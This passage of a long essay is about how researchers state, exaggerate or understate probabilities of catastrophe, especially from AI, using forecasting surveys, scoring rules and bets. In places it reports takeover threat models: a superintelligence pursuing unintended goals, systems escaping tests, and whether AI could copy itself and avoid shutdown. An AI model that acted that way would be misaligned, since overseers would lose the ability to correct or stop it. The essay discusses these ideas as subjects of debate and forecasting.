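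In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' founders, urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would be expensive, but someone with a low credence in catastrophe could still sign if they expected it to remove enough of the risk. If a slowdown cost $2 trillion and the catastrophe would be a loss of $16 quadrillion, someone who thinks it would remove a tenth of the risk could sign with a credence as low as 0.125 percent. Someone who thinks it would remove only a thousandth would need a credence of at least 12.5 percent. A person who puts the risk at 5 percent might therefore sign while a colleague who puts it at 10 percent refuses.

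## Whether exaggeration wins support, and what it costs

A researcher who knows what she believes may still want to say something more dramatic. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but that as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster. He said they need public support for that, which requires media coverage, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest," though he hoped that meant "being both."

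Critics often repeated the remark without its last sentence. In *Resources and Population*, the economist Julian Simon also falsely quoted Schneider as recommending "stretching the truth." Simon later told the editor that these words were wrong. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave scientists no time to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer articles and books for anyone who wanted the details. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to make clear that deciding how to respond to a risk is a value judgment.

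The clarification fits the sentence his critics left out. But a speaker who makes "little mention" of doubts can still mislead people without saying anything false. If a researcher who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone spends an interview describing how it might do so and never gives the figure, many viewers will think she expects it to happen. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, objects that scientists face the bind only when they try to influence the public and policy. That is true, but a researcher who finds a serious danger has good reason to tell people about it.

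Simon also wrote that he knew of no evidence that false warnings of doom do more good than harm. Their net effect depends partly on whether stating a higher probability wins more support.

### Reasons to say a higher number

Asteroid scientists once had little money, and few people took the danger they studied seriously. In *Colliding Worlds*, Mellor (2007) examined how a small group of them spent about 20 years promoting the idea that an impact could destroy civilization. They repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, despite concerns about putting weapons in space. Mellor argues that the astronomers had adopted a familiar story in which technology saves the world, and that this story drew them toward military solutions.

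Both groups could gain from the alliance. According to spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002), General Simon Worden of US Space Command complained that people told him to worry about more immediate threats than one that strikes every 50 million years. But he kept drawing attention to asteroids, and the US Air Force paid for LINEAR, a search program in New Mexico. A 1999 opinion piece in Times Higher Education called the search for dangerous asteroids "a useful wheeze for getting more cash into solar system studies."

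Mellor's argument is more about stories and alliances than about false numbers, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone did. Asteroid scientists have also played dangers down at times. When British newspapers reported in 2002 that the asteroid 2002 NT7 might hit Earth in 2019, David Morrison of NASA told worried members of the public that the odds were a million to one against. He urged his colleagues to describe all such objects in the same calm words, so that journalists would learn to treat them as routine. In 2026 he and Mark Boslough published a paper on misinformation about impacts. *New Paper Tackles Misinformation About Asteroid Impacts* (Kennedy, 2026) describes the problem as a bus-sized asteroid becoming a "civilization-ending" headline.

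Scientists who correct such headlines may also be protecting their own reputations. But if so, self-interest doesn't always favor the higher number.

### Reasons to say a lower number

Some scientists worry more about seeming alarmist than about being ignored. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, compared earlier climate projections with what later happened and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes, while overestimates were less common. For example, satellites measured a sea-level rise of about 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006, but the IPCC's best estimate had been less than 2. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama." They suggest that scientists associate good science with restraint and lack of emotion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a reassuring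 one.

Underestimates can have other causes. Scientists could not model the flow of ice sheets well, and a projection that leaves out some of the melting ice will be too low even if the scientists who made it were not afraid of sounding dramatic. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that these projections were cautious than why they were.

Some people who work on AI safety see a similar habit in their own field. They complain that organizations emphasized low estimates of the risk because these were easier to defend and already high enough to justify the work. Readers then mistook the low estimates for the organizations' real opinion.

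Managers who want a project to go ahead have a more obvious reason to prefer a low estimate of the risk. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, spent hours the day before arguing that the launch was too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

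NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, while at the managers' figure it could have expected to lose one in 274 years of daily launches.

The shuttle's record before the disaster couldn't settle the disagreement. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of being lost, there would still be a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. With so little evidence against the low figure, managers could hold on to it without lying.

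### Whether people need to think a disaster is likely

Overstating a probability can win support only if people are more willing to act when they think a disaster is more likely. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,971 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about asteroids. They asked respondents how likely an impact was in their lifetime, from less than 1 percent to more than 75 percent, and how funding for planetary defense should change, on a five-point scale from "greatly reduce" to "greatly increase."

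More than half of the respondents overestimated the danger by choosing an answer above the lowest one. People who gave higher probabilities supported funding slightly more, by 0.077 points for each step up the probability scale, after adjustment for age, politics and several other differences. Going from the lowest probability to the highest would therefore add less than half a point.

People's probability estimates may not have caused even this small difference. Melamed and colleagues did not test whether changing people's estimates changed their support. People who already like planetary defense may read more about asteroids and come to think an impact is more likely. Men gave lower probabilities than other respondents but supported more funding. Support was also more closely associated with the priority people gave to space activities in general than with their probability estimates.

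Most respondents didn't need a high probability to take asteroid impacts seriously. When Melamed and colleagues asked them to divide an imaginary disaster budget, they gave about a tenth of it to planetary defense. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, people ranked an asteroid impact as the second least likely of 100 possible concerns. But in a poll from the same year, most Americans called planetary defense a top priority for the space program.

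The history of the program supports the same conclusion. Melamed and colleagues report that NASA's funding for planetary defense grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years. Astronomers had by then found most of the large asteroids and sharply lowered their estimate of the danger. In 2008 Boslough and Alan Harris argued that the threat from impacts was at least 1,000 times smaller than the threat from climate change. But according to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, they thought the people who warned about asteroids had been much more successful than those who warned about the climate.

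Planetary defense is cheap and threatens no large industry, which probably helps it win support more than any estimate of the probability of an impact does. A researcher who wants a ban on advanced AI faces rich opponents, so she has a stronger motive to exaggerate than an astronomer who wants a telescope. The asteroid survey doesn't show whether exaggerating would work for her.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

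This counts against the complaint, made in the *Nature* editorial that Price criticized, that talk of doomsday distracts people from present problems. It doesn't show that exaggeration works, because the experiments varied the topic of the headlines and not the probability of the catastrophe. We can't tell from them whether "20 percent" persuades more people than "2 percent." People can also become more concerned without becoming willing to pay for anything.

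### Whether admitting doubt loses trust

A speaker might leave out her doubts because she expects admitting them to make listeners trust her less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website, some participants read a figure alone and others read the same figure with its uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the text described it in words, for example by saying that the true figure might be higher or lower, while giving a numerical range lowered trust little.

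Acknowledging some kinds of uncertainty can increase trust. In *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans different versions of a sea-level forecast. People trusted scientists more when the forecast included a best case and a worst case than when it gave a single prediction. Including only the worst case did not help. The benefit of including both cases disappeared when participants also read that storm surges are unpredictable, so nobody could predict the full effects of sea-level rise.

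That last result is discouraging for AI researchers, who often have to say that they may have overlooked something important. Admitting this may not earn them any trust, but the experiment gives them little reason to hide it. A researcher who can honestly say "probably about 3 percent, and I'd be surprised if it were above 20" will probably get a better reception than one who says "nobody knows."

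Listeners also respond to how a speaker behaves. In *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef distinguishes between being certain that a claim is true and being self-assured, which depends on things like tone of voice and willingness to speak up. She describes a study in which students watched people work in groups and judged their competence. The students' judgments depended far more on how self-assured people seemed than on how certain they said they were of their answers. A researcher can therefore sound as though she knows her subject without exaggerating the probability. She can say "I think there's a 5 percent chance" calmly, explain how she arrived at it and propose something to do about it. An official who questions her for an hour may judge her differently from students watching a short video.

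Claiming certainty can backfire if people discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had people read testimony from witnesses who turned out to be wrong about a detail. The witnesses who had been sure of the detail lost more credibility than those who had been unsure. Forecasters of a catastrophe run less risk of this, because if nothing happens by 2100, people still can't tell much about whether the right probability was 1 percent or 10. People are more likely to discover that a forecaster exaggerated by learning that she gave a friend a lower number than she gave a journalist.

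### How listeners adjust for exaggeration

Suppose an official knows that some researchers exaggerate but can't tell which. Of those who tell her "10 percent," half believe it and half believe 1 percent. If she takes their average belief as her guide, she should treat the statement as though the speaker had said

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

The more common exaggeration becomes, the less the same words are worth.

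| Share of "10 percent" speakers who believe 1 percent | What the official should hear |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.9% |

If half the speakers exaggerate, the exaggerators still gain, because the official treats their 1 percent as 5.5 percent. Honest speakers are worse off. For example, a researcher who believes the catastrophe is 10 percent likely might recommend the $10 million research program from the break-even table, in the version that removes 1 part in 100 million of the risk. The program is worth its cost if the catastrophe is more than 6.25 percent likely, so the researcher is right to recommend it based on that 10 percent estimate, but the official treats the estimate as 5.5 percent and turns the program down.

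The honest researcher might then say "20 percent" to get the official to believe 10 percent. But she would then be exaggerating too, and once enough people did the same, the official would have to discount "20 percent" as well, so estimates would rise without giving anyone more information about the danger.

Few officials know how many speakers exaggerate. Exaggeration can work well for a while, because an official who trusts everybody will act on the full 10 percent. But an official who has just caught somebody exaggerating may stop listening to the whole field. The Breakthrough Institute's *America’s Honest Brokers* warns that each scientific claim that turns out to be false may further alienate people who already distrust scientists. A researcher who exaggerates therefore risks not only her own credibility but also that of colleagues who have not agreed to the risk.

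Understating a risk does similar damage. If half of those who say "1 percent" privately believe 10, the official should again interpret the statement as 5.5 percent. A researcher with good evidence that a system is safe then can't reassure the official, who may needlessly delay something useful.

An honest speaker can limit the loss by giving reasons the official can check for herself, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether the person making it exaggerates. It would also help if the official could test a speaker's sincerity.

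### The 1998 XF11 alarm

People sometimes raise a false alarm without exaggerating. On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden, whose office collected asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union, announced that an asteroid more than a kilometer wide, 1998 XF11, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. His best estimate was that it would miss by about 46,000 kilometers, roughly an eighth of the way to the Moon. He said a collision was unlikely but not entirely out of the question, and newspapers around the world reported that an asteroid might be about to end civilization.

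The next day, astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990 and calculated that it would miss Earth by nearly a million kilometers. Marsden had asked for more observations, and in that sense the announcement worked. But astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory showed that the observations he already had were enough to put the chance of an impact in 2028 at practically zero. He had published a worryingly small miss distance before anyone had calculated the probability of a collision.

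Asteroid research doesn't seem to have lost support as a result. NASA opened its office for tracking near-Earth objects later that year, and astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 and arranged to check one another's calculations before announcing a possible impact. The alarm may have contributed to this interest, but so may the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 and two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which came out in the summer of 1998.

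The new procedures didn't stop the headlines. After a week of observations, astronomers could not rule out that the asteroid 2003 QQ47 would hit Earth in 2014, and one headline read "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014" (Kaplinsky, 2003, *Near Earth, but far out*). The wording of the scale may have made such stories worse. *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* points out that level 1 called for "careful monitoring," an instruction meant for astronomers that ordinary readers could not follow.

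Waiting for certainty can do more harm than a false alarm. *Hunting for killer asteroids* (2008), based on a talk by Alan Harris, discusses an object that LINEAR detected on January 13, 2004. Its first few positions were consistent with an impact within about a day and a half, and some astronomers put the chance at one in four. They had only hours to decide whether to warn anyone. An amateur astronomer then checked where the object would appear if it were going to hit, and found nothing there. If clouds had blocked his view, the astronomers would have had to choose between issuing a warning that would probably be a false alarm and staying silent about a one in four chance of an impact.

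None of these alarms required the public to do anything, so they reveal little about what happens when people have to act on a warning. Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected, probably because fewer people took shelter.

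Forecasters who issue these warnings are not exaggerating, since a missed tornado can be much worse than an unnecessary hour in a basement, but they still lose some of the public's attention. An AI researcher who calls for expensive precautions can expect to lose attention too if nothing happens, and she will lose more if she said that disaster was imminent. If she put the chance at 2 percent, she can truthfully point out that disaster was always unlikely.

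### The dispute over a book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. They say they are not exaggerating, and they call for an international ban on building such systems.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, and readers who take the title as a forecast that everyone will die have overlooked the "if". Someone who agrees with the claim but gives governments an even chance of preventing superintelligence should put the overall probability that everyone dies at about 50 percent.

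Yudkowsky and Soares start from the danger that training gives a system goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced people who use contraception. They think a superintelligence would also end up with unintended goals, and that it could achieve almost any of them better without people in its way. On their account, engineers couldn't learn by fixing their failures as they usually do, because the first serious failure would kill them.

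Several reviewers accept that the danger is serious but reject the book's near-certainty. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the control experiments with GPT-4, liked most of the book but thought its confidence unjustified. The philosopher William MacAskill found its arguments weak, including the comparison with evolution, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a system, test it in many situations and retrain it when they see something wrong. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that much of the case depends on AI suddenly becoming far more powerful, which the book does too little to establish. If progress is gradual, people may be able to learn from failures in weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a system too weak to escape may fail on the first one that can.

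This is mainly a disagreement about what the evidence supports, so Yudkowsky and Soares are exaggerating only if they privately believe something milder than what they wrote. If they believe what they wrote, saying "20 percent" to sound reasonable would mislead people. In *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), Soares urges people who worry about AI to say what they believe without embarrassment. A researcher who puts the probability at 5 percent can follow the same advice.

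An honest claim can still do harm if it is wrong. Some readers who find near-certainty absurd may also dismiss a colleague who puts the probability at 10 percent. Others may find 10 percent moderate by comparison and listen to her for the first time. The book became a bestseller, but we can't tell from its sales which effect is larger, because people also buy books they disagree with.

The size of the estimate also matters for policy. Suppose safety research could halve the risk. Someone who starts at 95 percent would still face a risk of nearly one in two, and would probably want a ban. Someone who starts at 4 percent would be left with 2 percent, and might think a ban would do more harm than good because it would delay medical advances. If Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, a reader who trusts them may support the wrong policy even though nobody has lied to her.

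### Whether some advocates need a high number

Some people in the AI safety movement suspect that the highest estimates of AI risk partly reflect politics. Many early advocates had libertarian sympathies and generally opposed restrictions on new technology. A person who thinks governments should stop a company only when disaster is nearly certain, but wants them to stop AI companies, has a motive to conclude that disaster is nearly certain, and may do so sincerely. Others in the movement say they rarely encounter this reasoning and often hear that even a 1 or 5 percent risk would justify serious action.

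The suspicion is plausible about some individuals, but there is little evidence that it explains high estimates in general. The cause may also run the other way. Someone who already thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain has no need to ask whether a 5 percent chance would be enough, so she may talk as though near-certainty were the standard. Researchers could test this by asking people how probable a disaster must be before a government should intervene, and then comparing their estimates for several technologies. If the suspicion is right, people with a strict standard should give higher estimates for the technologies they want to restrict than equally well-informed people with a looser standard.

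An advocate who notices this motive in herself can argue about how much risk justifies action instead of how likely the catastrophe is. Health inspectors close dirty kitchens even though any one meal would probably make nobody ill, and few people think they must first prove that the next customer will die. If she thinks a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to restrict AI, she can say so and defend that threshold. Her opponents can then dispute how much risk is acceptable without having to guess whether she believes her own estimate.

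## Checking whether a stated probability is what the speaker believes

When a researcher tells a funder that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, the funder may have to act on the figure without knowing whether she believes it. He can score her forecasts, check the figure against her other opinions, look at how she behaves or ask her to bet on it. All of these methods work less well for unlikely catastrophes than for ordinary events.

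### Bets

A bet is the strongest check, because someone who misstates her probability can lose money. Kent, the physicist who criticized the collider assessments, has a bet with another physicist, Renato Renner, on whether physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. Kent thinks a future theory might allow measurements that reveal more about a quantum system than the current one does. He wins 100 cases of wine if this happens by 2040 and owes Renner one case if it doesn't.

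If Kent's credence is p, his expected gain in cases of wine is

100 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 101p − 1.

This is positive whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. The bet therefore implies that Kent's credence is above about 1 percent, but doesn't indicate how far above. In 2026 he published a table of his credences in various speculative ideas, including 0.1 for "post-quantum" measurements. At 10 percent, his expected gain from the bet is 9.1 cases. At 2 percent it would still be about one case, so his willingness to bet is little evidence that he believes the higher figure. The table also sets no deadline for discovering such measurements, so he could hold a credence of 10 percent that they are possible and a much lower one that physicists will discover them by 2040.

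The same odds imply that Renner's credence is at most about 1 percent, so the bet is good evidence that the two men disagree. These limits assume that both men value the wine in proportion to its quantity. If 100 cases are worth only 30 times as much to Kent as one, the floor on his credence rises to 1/31, or about 3 percent. If he mainly enjoys the publicity, there may be no floor.

A listener can learn more by asking for the worst odds a speaker would accept. If Kent would bet one case against 20 but not against 10, his credence is between 1/21 and 1/11, or roughly 5 to 9 percent. The stakes also have to outweigh whatever the speaker gains by misleading people. The risk of losing $50 won't deter a researcher who hopes a frightening number will bring her a $1 million grant.

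### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who sincerely thinks human extinction is likely should still refuse an ordinary bet on it, because she would lose money if she were wrong and could not collect if she were right.

The usual workaround is for the skeptic to pay first. He gives her $1,000 now, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if people are still around. Suppose savings earn 4 percent a year, so $1,000 grows to $1,480 in that time. If she sees no chance of extinction, she should agree to repay at most $1,480. If she thinks the probability of extinction is p, her chance of having to repay is only 1 − p, so she can agree to repay up to $1,480 / (1 − p).

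| Credence in extinction within ten years | Largest repayment she should accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1,480 |
| 1% | $1,495 |
| 10% | $1,644 |
| 50% | $2,960 |

The method can distinguish someone who expects disaster from someone who doesn't, but it is nearly useless for small probabilities. A credence of 1 percent adds $15 to the repayment, the same amount as raising the interest rate from 4 to 4.1 percent. The skeptic also has to trust the speaker to repay, though someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. And if a bank would lend her money more cheaply, she may turn down the bet even if she believes what she has said.

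The speaker can more easily bet on an earlier event that would change her estimate, such as whether a test will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. Whichever side wins can then collect, but the bet shows only how likely she thinks that result is. The listener still has to ask what she would conclude from it about extinction.

### Why scores hardly punish a misstated small risk

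Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to reward honesty. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster's credence is p and she states q, the score she should expect is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her statement affects only the last term, so she does best by stating q = p. Misreporting raises her expected penalty by the square of the gap between what she says and what she believes. If she believes 1 percent and says 10 percent, the increase is 0.09², or 0.0081. If she says 0.1 percent, it is 0.009², or about 0.00008.

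Suppose a tournament fines forecasters $1,000 per point of Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening would raise her expected fine by about $8 if she said 10%, and by about 8 cents if she said 0.1%. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, saying 0.1% would mean she understated the expected deaths by 72 million.

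A logarithmic rule, under which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, treats exaggeration and understatement less unequally. If she believes the probability is 1 percent, saying 10 percent adds 0.071 to her expected penalty and saying 0.1 percent adds 0.014, so the added penalty for exaggerating is about five times as large instead of 100 times. But an expected penalty is an average over many forecasts. In any one tournament, the rare event will probably not happen, and a forecaster who said 0.1 percent will then score better than one who honestly said 1 percent.

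New scales don't change this. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a "Brier Index" for ForecastBench, its comparison of human and AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the index converts Brier scores to a scale on which 50 percent matches always guessing even odds and 100 percent is perfect foresight. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how forecasters rank. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have an answer yet, mostly those with the shortest deadlines, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

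Organizers can avoid waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This reward gives a forecaster with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

### Asking for more than one number

Making up several probabilities that fit together is harder than making up one. In Kent's table, the chance that post-quantum measurements exist and in theory give much more powerful computing is 0.04, and the chance that they do so in the medium term is 0.01. Combined with his 0.1 chance that such measurements exist, these figures imply that if they exist, there is a 40 percent chance they would help computing in theory, and if they would, a 25 percent chance of a practical benefit in the medium term. A colleague who doubts the 0.01 can ask Kent to defend either of these percentages. Kent also says that credences a thousand times smaller than his could still justify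 the research, so he has less reason to inflate them.

For AI, a funder might ask how likely a catastrophe is if progress is slow and how likely it is if progress is fast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts this in May and June 2026, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
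|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians pass two simple tests. They rise with time, and they stay below the experts' estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, which is 15 percent by 2100 if progress is rapid. If a panelist whose answers match the medians then gave an overall figure of 20 percent for 2100, she would have to explain why it was higher than her figure for rapid progress.

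Speed does not necessarily explain the difference between 2 and 10 percent. Rapid progress may be more likely where governments regulate AI weakly, for example, and weak regulation would add to the risk at any speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts. An official who wants to know what slowing AI down would achieve has to ask that question directly.

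Asking the same question in different words can also help. A person who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 should give a 95 percent chance that people will still exist then. But honest people often give inconsistent answers, as the surveys with differently worded questions showed, so a mismatch is a reason to ask again before accusing anyone of lying.

Sometimes a stated probability misrepresents the speaker's belief because of how the question was worded. The Forecasting Research Institute prefers questions it can eventually score, so in spring 2026 it asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. A panelist might be sure that such AI will exist but doubt that her colleagues will recognize it, so her answer would look like skepticism about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP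 survey*, a forum post, found a similar problem in an earlier question to the panel. It argued that even a perfect reasoner should give different numbers for different versions of the question, and recommended asking separately about AI progress and the panel's accuracy. The institute corrected its description of the question but said that its main findings still stood.

### What would change her mind

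A speaker's present credence should be the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that tests will reveal dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. If she would then raise her estimate to 30 percent, she has to lower it to about 16 percent if the tests find nothing:

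0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15.7% = 20%.

If a speaker who gives a probability of 20 percent says she would raise it after a bad result but wouldn't lower it after a good one, she hasn't thought it through, or 20 percent is not what she believes.

Researchers have tried this kind of questioning on people who disagree strongly, including in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers had hoped that team competition and cash prizes for accuracy would bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

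A smaller project in April and May 2023 tried to find out why the groups still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The typical skeptic worked on it for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the typical worried expert. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants said the arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

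Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain it either. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried expert expected this in 2045. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is difficult. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

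When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the skeptics and the worried group gave similar probabilities, 30 percent and 40 percent. A journalist who heard only the skeptics' figure of 0.12 percent would have thought they were far less concerned about AI than they were.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of one skeptic and one worried participant. The skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of danger, and the worried group would worry somewhat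 less if years passed without any.

Most participants probably meant what they said, since their numbers fitted their reasons and they could name evidence against their own side. They could still have been biased. Both groups thought that a change of mind among their peers would be highly informative, which could mean that they respected their peers' judgment or that they wanted to agree with them.

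### When a forecast turns out wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

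The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same mistake. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that the gain was smaller than it looked, because the best earlier models had together solved three of the 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.

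In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

A sincere forecast can be less accurate than one from someone with a motive to exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies, whom people often accuse of hype, had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

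A listener can ask about these errors. Suppose that a year ago a panelist put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, and thought rapid progress was 20 percent likely. Her overall estimate should have been 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6 percent. If she now thinks rapid progress is 60 percent likely, it should be 6.8 percent. If she still says 3.6 percent, she should be able to say which of her other estimates has changed.

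Experts and superforecasters have updated their views somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so its success is little evidence about how likely those events had been.

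### What people's behavior reveals

The leader of an AI company who says that AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity may mean it, even if he keeps building it. Many listeners conclude that he can't, and he may be insincere, perhaps to attract investors by making the technology sound powerful. But he might also believe that the risk would be 21 percent if he left the field to less careful rivals, which would give him a reason to continue.

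Critics can fairly reply that every company can say this about its rivals, and that the risk may be higher because they all do. That is an objection to his estimate of how much his company helps, so it doesn't show that he privately thinks the risk is low.

He may also be weighing his own gains. Someone who expects an 80 percent chance of enormous wealth and fame might accept a 20 percent chance of disaster, as some people take very dangerous jobs for high pay. That would show that he gives little weight to everyone else, who would share the danger without agreeing to it, but it wouldn't show that he is lying about the odds.

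An action is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to take it than people who don't. If 80 percent of leaders who believe in a 20 percent risk would keep building, and so would 95 percent of leaders who don't believe in it, then seeing a leader keep building should lower a listener's probability that the leader is sincere only from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. The listener would learn more by asking what evidence would make the leader stop, and then watching what the leader does if it appears.

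Private choices are also weak evidence of the probability someone believes. A researcher who gives a 50 percent chance of extinction within 20 years may still pay into a pension, because she will need the money if humanity survives. Even quitting a well-paid job at an AI company in protest shows only that she thought the risk was high enough to justify leaving, and for some people 2 percent would be enough.

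A speaker may also have no settled belief about the probability. Some people in AI safety find it strange that so many AI researchers give a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance in surveys while the field seems so calm. One explanation is that a researcher who has never thought much about the question writes "10 percent" because the form requires a number. She isn't lying, but she might write something quite different next month, and the figure has little influence on what she does.

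### Who ends up answering

A small probability can be enough to justify working on a risk, but people who think the risk is large are more likely to work on it, so any poll of the field will overrepresent them.

Suppose that 1,000 young scientists consider working on AI safety. One hundred of them put the risk at 20 percent and the other 900 at 1 percent, so their average is 2.9 percent. If half of the worried group and a twentieth of the others enter the field, it will have 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. Their average estimate will be

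(50 × 20% + 45 × 1%) / 95 = 11%.

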